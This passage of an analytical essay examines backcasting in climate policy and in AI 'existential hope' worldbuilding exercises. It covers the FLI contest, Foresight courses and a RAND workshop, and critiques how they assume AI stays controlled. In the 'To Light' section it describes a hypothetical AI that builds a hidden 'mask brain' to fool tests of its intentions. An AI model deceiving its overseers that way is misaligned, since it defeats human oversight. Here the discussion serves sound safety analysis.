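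None of this shows that the Tyndall scenarios caused the Climate Change Act. Environmental groups campaigned for it, all the main parties supported it, and the 60% target was already government policy. The scenarios did identify aviation and shipping as a missing part of that policy. In 2021 ministers agreed to count both in the carbon budget for 2033 to 2037, more than 20 years after the royal commission acknowledged leaving them out.

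### Carbon removal in climate pathways

Kevin Anderson, who devised the Tyndall project's backcasting method, later became a prominent critic of the pathways in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Those pathways resemble backcasts because modellers set an end state, such as warming of no more than 2°C, and use a computer to search for a way to reach it.

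The temperature limit implies a limit on the total carbon dioxide that people can ever emit. Most of the models calculate the cheapest way to meet that limit by 2100. Emissions can exceed it for a few decades if something later removes the excess from the air. The usual method in the models was bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), in which farmers grow crops that absorb carbon dioxide, a power station burns them, and the operator captures the gas and stores it underground.

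BECCS was attractive to the models partly because it supplies energy as well as removing carbon, and partly because of discounting, which gives future costs less weight than present ones. At a discount rate r, a cost C that falls t years from now counts today as:

present cost = C ÷ (1 + r)^t

Suppose removing a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $200 in 50 years. At a discount rate of 5%, that is equivalent to about $17 today in the model. If cutting a tonne now costs $50, the model's lowest-cost plan is to postpone the cut and remove the tonne later. That plan depends on the removal technology working at the assumed price, and on people then being willing to pay for it.

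Delay was another reason. Emissions kept rising while researchers published 2°C pathways, so less of the carbon budget remained each time they ran the models. The IPCC reported in 2014 that many models could not produce a pathway to the most ambitious targets if action came late or if bioenergy and carbon capture were in short supply.

In "Duality in climate science" (2015), Anderson examined 400 IPCC scenarios with at least an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Of these, 344 (86%) assumed large-scale carbon dioxide removal, using technology that barely existed at the time. The other 56 assumed that world emissions would peak around 2010, which had not happened.

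Anderson and Glen Peters estimated in "The trouble with negative emissions" (2016) that the energy crops would need an area one to two times the size of India. They also pointed out that modellers usually report net emissions, which hides how much removal a pathway contains. If factories and vehicles emit 15 billion tonnes in 2070 and power stations remove 15 billion, the graph shows zero, and a reader could easily conclude that people had stopped burning fossil fuels.

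Pete Smith and colleagues calculated in 2016 that BECCS in the 2°C scenarios removed an average of about 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2100. The 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, an international assessment, found that people were removing about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. BECCS and all other new methods together removed about 1.3 million tonnes, roughly a nine-thousandth of the amount that BECCS alone removed in the scenarios.

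New plants will raise that figure. Stratos, a plant in Texas that filters carbon dioxide from the air, is designed to capture 500,000 tonnes a year. Stockholm Exergi began work in 2025 on a biomass plant that should capture 800,000. If both ran at full capacity, they would only double the 1.3 million.

The comparison is a little unfair because the pathways put most of the removal after 2050, so today's small industry could still become a large one. But to remove even 1 billion tonnes a year by 2050, the new methods would have to grow by about 28% every year from 2023. Solar power has grown that fast for long periods, but buyers wanted the electricity. Hardly anyone benefits directly from a tonne of buried carbon dioxide, so removal depends on governments or voluntary buyers to pay for it.

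Modellers reply that their pathways exposed this dependence but never recommended it. In a 2014 article, Ottmar Edenhofer and Jan Minx, who helped lead that year's IPCC report on cutting emissions, compared scientists to mapmakers and politicians to navigators. On this view, researchers describe the possible pathways and what each would involve, and governments choose among them. The report's summary for policymakers did say that these pathways typically relied on BECCS and planting forests, and that the availability of such methods was uncertain.

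I think this reply is right about what the modellers intended. Without their work, fewer people would have known how much a 2°C limit depended on removal. Modellers also responded to the criticism by looking for other routes. In 2018 Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues found that changes such as eating less meat, electrifying faster and using energy more efficiently could greatly reduce the need for removal but not eliminate it. Much of the removal was therefore a requirement of the pathways modellers had happened to study, and only part seemed hard to avoid.

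The reply doesn't settle what happened after publication. The 2015 Paris Agreement calls for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century but doesn't specify how much any country should remove, so governments could adopt the temperature limit without accepting a share of the removals. The requirement was still in the reports, but no one had the job of meeting it.

### An owner, a budget, a law and a date

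The table compares six requirements from these cases by whether each had somebody responsible for it, funding, an applicable law, and a deadline.

| Requirement | Owner | Budget | Law | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood storage and other uses share the Noordwaard | Water ministry | Large | River safety rules | 2015 | Built |
| British targets count aviation and shipping | Ministers | Little needed | Climate Change Act | 2012, to decide or explain | Agreed in 2021 |
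| Farmland in Winterswijk serves several purposes | Province | About €5 million | Local plan allows it | None binding | Survives on a small scale |
| Novel proteins replace 40% of Dutch meat | None after 1996 | Research grants | None | 2035 | Goal abandoned |
| British power stations capture carbon | Energy ministry | £1 billion, withdrawn | No duty to build | None binding | None operating by the end of 2025 |
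| The world removes billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide | None | Small | No national shares | After 2050 | Barely begun |

Setting a deadline did little by itself. The protein project had deadlines in 2005 and 2035, and the first passed without consequences for anyone. British ministers announced a date for zero-carbon homes, then cancelled the policy a year before that date.

Funding mattered more, but only while it lasted. Research grants kept Dutch scientists working on proteins until Profetas ended, and British companies spent years preparing carbon capture bids before the Treasury withdrew the £1 billion. A requirement that takes 30 years to meet needs funding through many budgets, and a finance ministry can cut that funding in any of them.

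Giving a requirement an owner helps only if the owner wants it met and has the power to act. The Dutch Ministry of Agriculture became responsible for meat alternatives while also looking after the meat industry. The planners in Zealand wanted the energy savings, but Damsø and colleagues acknowledged that other bodies would have to carry out the plan.

These six cases are hand-picked, and the direction of causation is uncertain. Politicians may pass laws mainly for requirements that are already popular or cheap, in which case those requirements would have done well without them. Flood protection had strong public support before anyone drew up a plan for the Noordwaard. Coal power was also easier to end than gas heating, because a few companies owned the power stations and most households noticed no difference.

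Aviation and shipping are a better test, because ministers had reasons to leave them out. Airlines opposed stricter limits, and governments still hadn't agreed how to divide the emissions among countries. The Climate Change Act gave ministers until the end of 2012 either to include these emissions or to explain to Parliament why they had not. In December 2012 they explained, and put off the decision. Their explanation put the omission on public record, and the Climate Change Committee kept recommending inclusion until ministers agreed to it in 2021.

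## How existential-hope exercises have applied backcasting to AI

No law like the Climate Change Act makes anyone explain an omission in an exercise about AI. But the organisers choose which questions participants must answer, including whether to ask how people kept AI under control. From 2022 to 2026, two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and the Foresight Institute, ran several exercises that treated this question very differently.

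### A contest to describe 2045

The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other powerful technologies, opened a worldbuilding contest in January 2022. Worldbuilding means describing a fictional or future world in consistent detail, including its technology, institutions and daily life. Novelists and film-makers do it to give their stories a setting. Here the setting was the real world in 2045, and the organisers fixed some facts about it:

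- AGI has existed for at least five years, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- The world has had no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future looks bright.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams from 44 countries entered, and 20 became finalists. Each team submitted two short stories about a day in 2045, answers to 14 questions, a piece of art, music or video, and a timeline. The timeline needed two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for every year from 2022 to 2045. Teams that covered fewer than 23 years were at a disadvantage, and the organisers disqualified any that covered fewer than ten.

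The contest's 23-year timeline had 69 entries, slightly more than the average SCENES group produced in Paris. But 44 of the SCENES entries were obstacles, and the contest's timeline had no place to list them.

The questions did more to bring out requirements. The first was how the world had ensured that AGI "remained safe and controlled, at least so far". Others were whether one AI system was far more powerful than the rest, how the world had avoided arms races and wars, and how countries had changed the way they governed new technology. Entrants could write up to 250 words on each of these, out of 3,750 for all 14 answers, so the answer about keeping AGI safe got one fifteenth of the space.

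Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, said in *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) that he wanted people to imagine a world they would like and then work out "what would have to happen between now and then". He also said the entrants' job included explaining how people had kept control of AGI. This is essentially backcasting, though it wasn't called that and the rules didn't tell entrants to fill in the timeline backward from 2045.

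The organisers stipulated that AGI had caused no catastrophe and asked entrants to explain how. This is like the transport planners in the earlier example stipulating that every car ran on clean power, then asking where the power came from. The organisers told entrants in the first question that AGI needs controlling, so entrants didn't have to discover this themselves. But every entrant had to work out what control would take and write something about it.

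### How four of the worlds kept AGI under control

The winners and finalists gave quite different answers. Here are four, each with the assumption it seems to depend on most.

| World | How people keep AGI safe | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| To Light | Researchers question an AI about the future it expects, and the answers frighten governments into cooperating | People can read an AI's beliefs |
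| Jackson Wagner's entry | Better-run governments recognise the danger and merge the leading AI projects | Governments adopt new institutions in time |
| Core Central | One central AGI system governs the world | The system serves the people it governs |
| Hall of Mirrors | People keep AGI at a distance and use narrower AI instead | Nobody lets the AGI out |

"To Light", by Mako Yass of Auckland, won first prize. It has a miracle pill that cures most diseases, an almost even distribution of wealth, and people living in huge structures around the sun. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine*, an episode of a podcast series about the winning worlds, Yass said he was attracted to the contest because other people complained that no world could satisfy all the conditions in the rules, and he thought he could find one that did.

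Yass explained the plan behind the story in an appendix for readers who already worry about AI. Researchers first learn to decode how an AI stores its knowledge by searching for familiar patterns of facts, such as that the sky is above the ocean and both are blue. They then query that knowledge directly, asking, for example, whether anything like a human would still be walking around in 100 years if they gave the AI unmonitored access to the internet. If the AI predicts that the answer is no, the researchers tell world leaders, who stop racing one another and form an alliance that every advanced AI laboratory has to join.

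This is a proper chain of derived requirements, and a reader can dispute each link. A safe AGI requires an international project to build it, and the project requires governments to stop racing. To stop, they need convincing evidence of danger, which requires a way to read an AI's expectations.

Yass disputed some of them himself. An AI that anticipated the inspection might build what he calls a "mask brain", which sincerely believes that all is well while a small hidden part waits for its chance. "I don't know how to prevent this," he wrote. He had thought of the problem while preparing the entry but set it aside to finish on time. An early version also accidentally implied that the questions could prove an AI was aligned, which they can't, and the organisers let him correct it. He also called it hand-wavy to have an international convention agree in a week on how to combine everyone's preferences.

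His partial answer is that the questions don't have to work every time, because one clear confession might be enough to alarm governments. But a confession would only get the alliance started, and the alliance would still have to work out how to align an AGI.

Yass left some of the worst risks out of the entry because he thought it irresponsible to discuss them in material for the public. In the podcast's description of "To Light", tests reveal an AI's "true intentions and expectations". The backward reasoning included the requirement that an AI not be able to fool these tests, but the description leaves it out, so anyone who learns about the vision there will miss its author's main doubt, that an AI might fool them.

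In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner summarised his own entry and several rivals'. In his world, governments use AI to help with research and analysis, and adopt prediction markets, in which people bet on the effects of a policy. Countries copy whatever works because they want to grow as fast as their neighbours. In 2038, military AI systems in the United States and China misread each other's manoeuvres, and for about a day each country thinks the other is invading. Two years later, the great powers agree to merge the top AI projects into a single alignment research effort.

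In Wagner's entry, researchers have not made superintelligence safe by 2045. The organisers' question allowed for this with the phrase "at least so far". This is a strength of the entry, because readers can see which requirement is still unmet. The entry is weaker on its new institutions. Wagner admitted in a comment under the Future of Life Institute's announcement that he had made them look effortless and inevitable when they were really a long shot. He also told readers not to treat any of the entries as evidence that alignment would work itself out.

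The other two worlds rely less on persuading governments. In "Core Central", which was written by a team of seven academics and shared second place, one centralised AGI system governs everybody. This world depends on alignment more than any of the others, since nobody outside the system could easily overrule it. In "Hall of Mirrors", which won a third prize, people develop AGI but keep it at a distance while narrower systems transform medicine and therapy. Inequality persists, and AI splits society into media bubbles whose members can't agree about the world.

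Comparing the worlds helps in the same way as comparing COOL's two images of the Netherlands. "Hall of Mirrors" relies on containing AGI, so its end state doesn't require alignment. International agreement is a better candidate for a shared requirement. It's explicit in the first two worlds, and it's hard to see how everyone would accept one central system, or keep AGI at a distance, without some agreement or an authority able to impose one. Four worlds are too few to establish that, but the contest produced 144 answers to the same questions, and a tally of what they had in common would be more useful than any single winning entry.

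Wagner was surprised by how gloomy many of the other entrants' stories were about big companies and the climate, and found that many contestants didn't seem to realise alignment was difficult at all, though this is one competitor's impression and not a count. If it's right, a compulsory question makes people write an answer but doesn't ensure that they understand the problem.

### Six scenarios from one workshop

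The Foresight Institute held its Existential Hope Day in San Francisco on 27 February 2023. The speakers included Toby Ord, who had helped coin the term "existential hope". According to *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023), the primary aim was to get a clearer idea of what positive futures might look like, including the "what, how, and why". Duettmann and Erkers also wanted a balance between risks and opportunities.

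Attendees wrote six scenarios together. Each is a page or less in the report, which gives no ground rules or common date for them. The table lists what each scenario includes about the two conditions that come up most often for AI, and about how people reach the future it describes.

| Scenario | Alignment | Concentration of power | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Revolution | Absent, though people somehow prevent AI from harming society | A challenge: a few people might control AI | None |
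| Multigenerational Habitat in Space | Absent, and so is AI | Absent | Cheap energy makes the rest possible |
| AI-Enabled Personal Flourishing | Society "must ensure" that AI fits its values | Absent | None |
| Good Singularity | Stipulated: technology always advances in line with human values | Absent, though windfall trusts and a basic income share wealth | Signs of progress after 10 and 50 years |
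| Flying Cows | Absent | A past challenge: companies had centralised AI | People overcame the challenge, but not how |
| Human-AI Partnership | Absent: "aligned" describes people and communities | Absent | AGI and clean energy bring abundance |

Only two of the six treat aligning AI with human values as something the future depends on, and neither gives a method for doing so. "AI-Enabled Personal Flourishing" at least presents alignment as work that somebody has to do. "Good Singularity" simply declares that the singularity, which here means rapid technological advance, grows at the best possible rate and stays aligned throughout.

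"Good Singularity" is also the only scenario with dates. After ten years it has fewer wars, higher approval ratings for Congress, activist groups that start up faster, and windfall trusts, which would share out exceptional profits from AI. After 50 years the whole vision has come true. Apart from the trusts, these are mostly signs that things are going well, like "emissions fall to 45 by year 20" in the earlier example. Approval ratings for Congress could be high even while a company was training an AI that nobody could control.

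Under the removal test, the peaceful world, the thriving economy and the protected wildlife are all in doubt if technology keeps advancing at full speed but not in line with human values. If Congress stays unpopular, very little changes. Yet the scenario offers more support for the minor requirement, Congress's popularity, which people could look up each year, than for keeping technology in line with human values, which everything else depends on.

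The workshop participants knew about alignment. Gaia Dempsey of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute spent a session on how coordination and forecasting could support it. Most of that is missing from the six scenarios. Calling them failed backcasts would be harsh, since the organisers mainly wanted to clarify what people hope for and had only one day. But the Foresight Institute published the scenarios as visions of the future, and Erkers later read them aloud on its *Existential Hope Special* (2023), where listeners heard them without the discussion of alignment.

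### A course that starts with AI under control

In 2025 Foresight launched *Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI*, a free online course made in partnership with the Future of Life Institute. The course takes about an hour and a half, during which participants build a world for 2035. Foresight's Existential Hope programme also ran a worldbuilding challenge about 2045, in which a world called "Rising Choir" came second.

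Participants use Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet*, which opens with a description of 2035. AI is "still a tool", powerful but under human direction, and it speeds up work in healthcare, energy, materials and space. But automation has disrupted office work, governments have not kept up, and many people are missing out on the benefits. Participants can add their own values, technologies and institutions, but the organisers ask them to keep to these constraints.

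So the organisers have stipulated that people control AI and left participants to deal with jobs and inequality. The first question in the 2022 contest was about that control, which the course takes for granted. A participant may derive useful requirements for sharing the benefits of AI, such as a new tax or a training scheme, without considering why AI is still a tool.

The fourth of the five modules has "backcasting" in its title. Participants summarise their vision, then write what happened in 2030, what happened in 2033, and what marked success in 2035. They name one obstacle or ethical tension, other paths their world might have taken, and one action somebody could take today. Finally, they say which part of the plan is too idealistic and how they would make it more realistic.

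The dates run forward. Someone could begin in 2030 with whatever seems likely and carry on to 2035, which is what the SCENES participants on the Narew found easier. Suppose a participant wants every rural clinic to have an AI system that helps nurses diagnose patients:

- In 2030, regulators approve the system.
- In 2033, the health ministry pays for it in the poorest districts.
- In 2035, nurses catch most cancers a year earlier.
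- The obstacle is that some nurses trust the system too much.

This answer is sensible and fits the worksheet well, but it doesn't explain why a company that could sell the ministry a system to replace the nurses hasn't done so. If the participant had started in 2035 and asked what kept AI a tool in 2034, they would have had to explain that first. The reason might be a law, a limit on what developers may build, or insurers refusing to cover more independent systems. Somebody would have to bring any of these about before 2034.

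Other parts of the worksheet come close. In the second module, participants state whether their technology uses "Tool AI" or "Replacement AI" and whether governments, companies or communities drive its development. The second choice is a version of the "who" question that Wangel found missing from earlier backcasts. But participants choose a type of AI without explaining what prevents a change from one type to the other. In the third module, they describe one governance mechanism that upholds at least two of their values. This could be a safety inspectorate, but it probably won't be if the values are, for example, privacy and beauty.

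The final module has space for a major crisis that the world overcame and for another self-criticism. These are good questions, but less demanding than a premortem, because a participant who is pleased with the clinics can write "funding might be difficult" and move on.

The lectures cover some of what the worksheet omits. Foresight Institute's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* lists lectures by Aguirre on whether AI will replace people, Helen Toner on who gets to decide its future, and Gary Ackerman on red teaming, which means attacking a plan to find its weaknesses. Foresight told readers of the forum LessWrong that the course probably wouldn't teach much that was new to people already worried about AI. It may be reasonable for beginners with 90 minutes to assume that someone else has solved the hardest problem, but the organisers should tell them that they are making this assumption.

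### What the 2026 challenge rewarded

In May 2026 Foresight's Existential Hope newsletter announced the AI Futures Challenge, with $10,000 in prizes for the best worlds. Entrants had to take the course first and submit a world by 30 June, and the organisers planned to name the winners in mid-July. They published four criteria:

- Imagination, meaning that the world contains something new.
- Ambition grounded in reality, meaning that it's close enough to the present that "you could trace a path there".
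- Coherence between technology, society, daily life and conflict.
- Hopefulness, meaning that it's worth building without being naive.

Only the second criterion directly concerned requirements, and it was undemanding, since entrants didn't have to trace a path as long as a judge could imagine one. The best overall world would win $5,000, and there were five prizes of $1,000 each for visuals, technology, inspiration, a transformed sector and an institution. The institution prize could have gone to a convincing design for a body that inspects AI systems or to one for a new kind of school.

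Suppose the judges score four criteria out of ten and weight them equally. A dazzling world that never explains how people control AI gets 9 for imagination, 5 for grounding, 8 for coherence and 9 for hopefulness, a total of 31. Another world, with a detailed account of inspections, failures and a treaty that nearly collapses, gets 6, 9, 9 and 6, a total of 30. This scoring gives the second entrant an incentive to cut the treaty and spend the time on the pictures instead.

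Some worlds in the course's gallery suggest how entrants treat the starting assumption. In "Promptopia 2035", AI exists mainly as Tool AI, as the worksheet proposed. In the summary of "The Dawn of the Living Council", corporate technology networks fail by 2035 and open-source AI replaces them. "Equilibrium" is about healthcare that combines human qualities with "flawless artificial intelligence", which assumes more than alignment. These examples are only opening lines from a large gallery, and the full entries may go further.

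### Two pathways to 2035

AI Pathways, which Foresight published in August 2025, is more substantial. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two long scenarios after interviewing experts and getting several rounds of comments from them. The Foresight Institute's announcement includes a backcasting question, "what would it actually take to get there?" The project's own page, Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, has a different question for each scenario. One is what happens if people choose to scale up tools and not agents, a what-if question that leads forward from a choice in the present.

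I would call the project a forward scenario with a chosen endpoint, because Foresight's account of how it made the reports mentions interviews and feedback but no stage of reasoning back from 2035. Foresight describes the reports as starting points for critique that include timelines, tensions and enabling conditions, not as predictions or endorsements. An "enabling condition" could be a requirement or something merely helpful.

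The Tool AI scenario describes powerful systems that assist people and have little independence of action. Three conditions stand out from Foresight's descriptions:

- Narrow, controllable systems can deliver many of the benefits that people expect from AGI.
- Developers choose to improve these systems instead of building autonomous ones.
- People keep oversight, and human judgment stays in charge.

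The first is a technical claim that researchers can test field by field. The second matters most, because a company that expects autonomous systems to earn more has a reason to build them. The third is close to the definition of Tool AI.

Aguirre, who contributed to the scenario, sets out stronger requirements in *Keep The Future Human*: caps on computing power that prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and mathematical proofs that guarantee certain properties of a program, such as that a human can shut it down. He calls the idea of such proofs very ambitious and acknowledges that people can now prove only simple properties of quite short programs. A cap on computing power is the kind of requirement backcasting needs, because governments would clearly be responsible for it and anybody can check whether it exists.

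At least one signpost has been unfavourable. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* credits an earlier forecast with predicting the quick takeover by coding agents in early 2026. An agent that writes software on instruction may still count as a tool, depending on how much it decides for itself. But the market has moved towards more independent agents, and a future in which AI is "still a tool" needs something to stop that trend.

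The second scenario is named after d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defines as decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive acceleration (Buterin 2025, *d/acc*). He wants people to speed up technology but to favour technologies that help them defend themselves over those that help them do harm. He proposed d/acc partly because he fears superintelligent AI could bring about doom or permanently disempower humanity.

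Foresight's version relies on cooperation from the bottom up, infrastructure that protects privacy, and defences that people build in from the start. It addresses concentration of power much more directly than the Tool AI scenario does. The cost is that more people hold powerful technology. If each of n groups has a chance p of causing a disaster with it in a given year, and the groups act independently, then:

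chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, the overall chance is about 3% for three groups and about 63% for 100. To get back to 3% with 100 groups, each group's chance has to fall to about 0.03%. Decentralisation therefore requires defences good enough to stop nearly all of the extra attempts. The word "differential" in the definition covers this requirement, and it's the easiest word for an enthusiast to forget.

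Alongside defence, Buterin considers a fallback in the same essay, which Dewar would class as a hedging action. Governments would be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. This would need international control over industrial computing hardware, so even a decentralised future might depend on one quite centralised institution.

Foresight later used d/acc to rate other people's ideas. Its staff set up a system that extracts ideas from 109 sources, including worlds in the course gallery, and has the AI model Claude score them. An idea gets up to five points each for being democratic, decentralised, defensive and differential, so it could score the full 20 even if nobody had considered what building it would require.

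Foresight also worked with Metaculus on forecasting questions about milestones in both scenarios. It offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the most insightful comments. That competition ended in November 2025, but forecasters can keep updating their answers until 2030. This improved on the other exercises because a well-worded question is a signpost, with a specific event and date, and strangers can publicly disagree about the odds.

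The forecasting questions stop in 2030, but the scenarios run to 2035, so the last five years have fewer checks, if any. The forecasts also estimate how likely a milestone is, not whether the scenario depends on it. If the forecast for an important milestone fell from 60% to 20%, anyone who looked would see the warning, but nobody would be responsible for responding.

### Why the organisers chose hope

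Aguirre mainly argued that people need goals. He compared society to a parent. A good parent tries to foresee and prevent everything that could hurt a child, but a parent who thinks about nothing else won't notice the child's opportunities. Anna Yelizarova, who ran the contest with him, added that hopeful futures are harder to imagine than bad ones, because a detailed hopeful future has to include answers to today's hardest problems.

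The Future of Life Institute also had practical reasons. It wanted ideas for its policy work, and several of its projects had come out of an earlier worldbuilding event in 2019. It also worried that vivid pictures of disaster make people react to the possibility of harm and ignore how likely it is. But vivid pictures of a good future may make readers overestimate its chances, just as imagining a win for Carter or Ford made that win seem more likely.

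Both institutes have continued in this direction. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* argues that positive stories build the determination people need to overcome obstacles, though some of the 13 scenarios in *Tomorrow's AI*, one of the institute's projects, go badly. The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) records a $485,000 grant to expand the Existential Hope programme and aim for "compelling, actionable visions", but most of the exercises so far have been more compelling than actionable.

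### The "easy mode" objection

Commenters on the contest announcement raised objections, some of them severe. Several expected superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, so they thought a recognisable world with five-year-old AGI was close to a contradiction. One of the organisers replied that they had wanted to change one thing at a time, and cited a Metaculus forecast that gave about a 20% chance of a gap of more than five years between the two. By that forecast, the scenario was possible, but a shorter gap was about four times as likely.

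Another commenter called the contest propaganda, arguing that any truly good future with superintelligence would frighten people alive today, so reassuring visions of one must be false. Wagner answered that if such a future is good, there must be honest ways to describe it that convey why. I find Wagner more convincing, particularly for 2045, which need not be humanity's final state.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the objection that matters most for backcasting. People asked to describe a good future will make convenient assumptions about things that affect the outcome but that nobody can change, such as how difficult alignment turns out to be. He imagined asking for optimistic stories about COVID in January 2020. Writers would have assumed a less infectious virus, more effective masks and a more obedient public, and a government that planned from those stories would have chosen lockdowns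 too weak to work.

Writers don't have to be dishonest for this to happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy, in which case the future goes well 90% of the time. If alignment is hard, it goes well only 10% of the time. Among the futures that go well, the share in which alignment was easy is:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

A group of writers who sampled good futures fairly would therefore make alignment easy in about 69% of their stories, although the chance that it is easy is only 20%. Their requirements would suit a world where alignment is easy, but there is an 80% chance that it is hard, and then people who followed those requirements would be missing whatever is needed to solve it.

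As a remedy, Kokotajlo proposed that contestants start with realistic settings for whatever they can't change, then describe the actions that lead from there to a good result. The actions could be very difficult, since people can still aim for them. Robust backcasting does much the same. An organiser agreed that success through people's own efforts was more useful to study than success through luck, and said the institute would consider adjusting the rules. Three years later, the course worksheet still began from the premise that AI was under human direction.

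Kokotajlo has since tried it himself. In July 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, published *Plan A*, which starts in a world heading for a bad outcome and sets out the best response the group could devise. Its central requirement is that people delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan under a headline about slowing the race to superintelligence, so even people who read only the headline learned what the good future depended on.

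## A policy workshop that backcast from a hopeful AI scenario

*Plan A* starts from the need to hold back superintelligence. Two years earlier, a workshop in Washington used a scenario that depended on a similar restraint, because AI in it had stopped short of AGI. The organisers mentioned this in one sentence of their two-page description, and nothing in their published account of the day suggests that anyone asked how this restraint had come about.

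RAND held the workshop on 12 June 2024 with the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present-day decisions. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025), in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, describe it as a pilot for a method they hope to use more widely with policymakers. They called the method backcasting, cited Robinson's work, and wanted to test whether adding history would improve it. The two organisations had worked together for two years, according to *New Report* (2025), an announcement from SIERC, an institute run by one of the paper's co-authors.

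### Twelve people and two futures

The 12 participants included senior business leaders, financiers, technologists, policy experts, executive branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with RAND or the Long Run Institute. Several had worked in government, so they probably knew more about how a requirement becomes a law than most people who enter worldbuilding contests.

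RAND had previously run a backcast for people who already shared the goal of ending road deaths in the United States. The participants in the AI workshop had no shared picture of a good future with AI and no time to develop one, so the organisers gave them two, both set in 2045.

They adapted "Rising Choir" from the world that came second in Existential Hope's challenge. Early-career people working in AI wrote the entries after Lempert taught them worldbuilding. The entrants probably wrote them during a course that Foresight Institute (2024) announced that January, which had eight weekly sessions on worlds set in 2045. In "Rising Choir", power is highly decentralised. An open-source AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. gathers the opinions of billions of people and proposes compromises on matters from a new drinking fountain to an international treaty. Humanoid robots, two for every person, do more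 than 95% of daily tasks, and the world economy is 20 times larger.

RAND staff wrote "The Singularis" as a less decentralised counterpart. In it, people with AI enhancements live in harmony with people without them, and everyone works ten hours a week. AI systems allocate resources and assign tasks for the whole society.

The organisers divided the participants into two groups, gave each group one scenario, and asked them to imagine that they had written a bestseller in 2045 about how AI, to most people's surprise, had allowed humanity to flourish. The groups had to work out what the key actions were between 2025 and 2030, how events played out after that, and which surprises helped or got in the way. After an hour, a journalist who covers AI interviewed a spokesperson from each group as if they were the book's author. Over lunch the participants heard three historical case studies, then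 spent another hour revising their pathways. The workshop lasted about seven hours and ended with a discussion of what governments should do soon.

The bestseller is a form of prospective hindsight, but the organisers' questions ran forward from 2025.

### One sentence about AGI

In the scenario that the "Rising Choir" group received before the workshop, "both regulatory and developmental limits" have kept AI from becoming AGI. Regulations also forbid remote (over-the-air) software updates to the robots because of past security problems.

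A backcaster could have learned a lot by working backward from the rule about updates. The rule stops an attacker or a careless manufacturer from altering billions of robots overnight, but it also stops the manufacturer from fixing a dangerous fault that quickly. A world of 9 billion people would have 18 billion robots. If each robot needs one visit a year, and a technician can make 20 visits a day for 250 days a year, the world needs 3.6 million technicians, whom somebody has to train and pay.

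The sentence about AGI combines two different reasons for its absence. Governments can impose regulatory limits, but developmental limits depend partly on how hard AGI is to build, which nobody can choose. The scenario needs no law against AGI if it stays out of reach until 2045, but if researchers could build it in 2032, regulation alone would have to stop them. The list of requirements should therefore include something like "AGI remains out of reach, or every country able to build it enforces a ban". Kokotajlo's objection to convenient assumptions applies here, and a cautious planner would prepare for needing the ban.

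Such a ban would be difficult to enforce in this future, where residents have a right to a basic amount of computing power and the scenario favours open-source software and decentralised authority. If training an AGI took the computing allowances of a million people, the residents of one large city could pool theirs to train one. Billions of people might vote through V.O.I.C.E. to forbid this, but someone would still have to find the computers and switch them off. Working backward is supposed to expose such conflicts.

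Lempert and colleagues left the condition out when they summarised the scenario in the main part of the proceedings. They kept the two robots per person, the 95% of daily tasks and the twentyfold growth, and described the robots as tightly regulated. The full scenario is in an appendix. The abstract is shorter still, and it also appears on other websites, such as the page *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* from CEPH, a research centre with which a co-author is affiliated.

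| Version of "Rising Choir" | AI has not become AGI | No over-the-air updates |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario sent to participants | Included, with two reasons | Included, with a reason |
| Summary in the main text | Left out | Left out, though robots are "tightly regulated" |
| Abstract, also on CEPH's website | Left out | Left out |

These sentences are easy to cut from a summary because they describe things that didn't happen. But anyone who reads only the summary will think the technology brought the benefits by itself.

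The condition may not have come from the competition. In the notes to its interview with the winners, Existential Hope describes their world without mentioning AGI. RAND staff edited the entry with ChatGPT's help and didn't mark their changes, so either the staff or the entrants could have added the condition.

### A subject the organisers set aside

The organisers told participants in advance that the workshop would not focus on existential risks from AGI. They wanted to discuss how powerful, widespread AI could lead to a broadly desirable future. That was reasonable, since an argument about whether AI might kill everyone could easily have used up all seven hours.

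However, the desirable future the organisers had handed out included the absence of AGI, so by treating AGI as a topic for a different workshop, they also set aside a condition of that future. Participants could have asked who enforced the limit on AGI without discussing doomsday.

"The Singularis" is a useful comparison because it lists existential hazards from AI among the struggles that continue in 2045. It also depends more heavily on alignment, because the abundance and the short working week are both in doubt if the systems that allocate resources pursue something other than what people intend. Yet Lempert and colleagues report no discussion in that group of how people kept those systems under control.

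Existential risk came up there only in connection with business. Participants recalled that many scientists had signed open letters about it in the early 2020s, and that large companies had then proposed licensing for AI. Some could see those proposals as regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. This is a fair concern about licensing, but it doesn't address the risk the scientists wrote about.

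One scenario ruled out AGI and the other presented the hazard as unresolved, yet neither group seems to have worked on the problem. The organisers' briefing or the participants' own interests may therefore have mattered more than the wording of either scenario.

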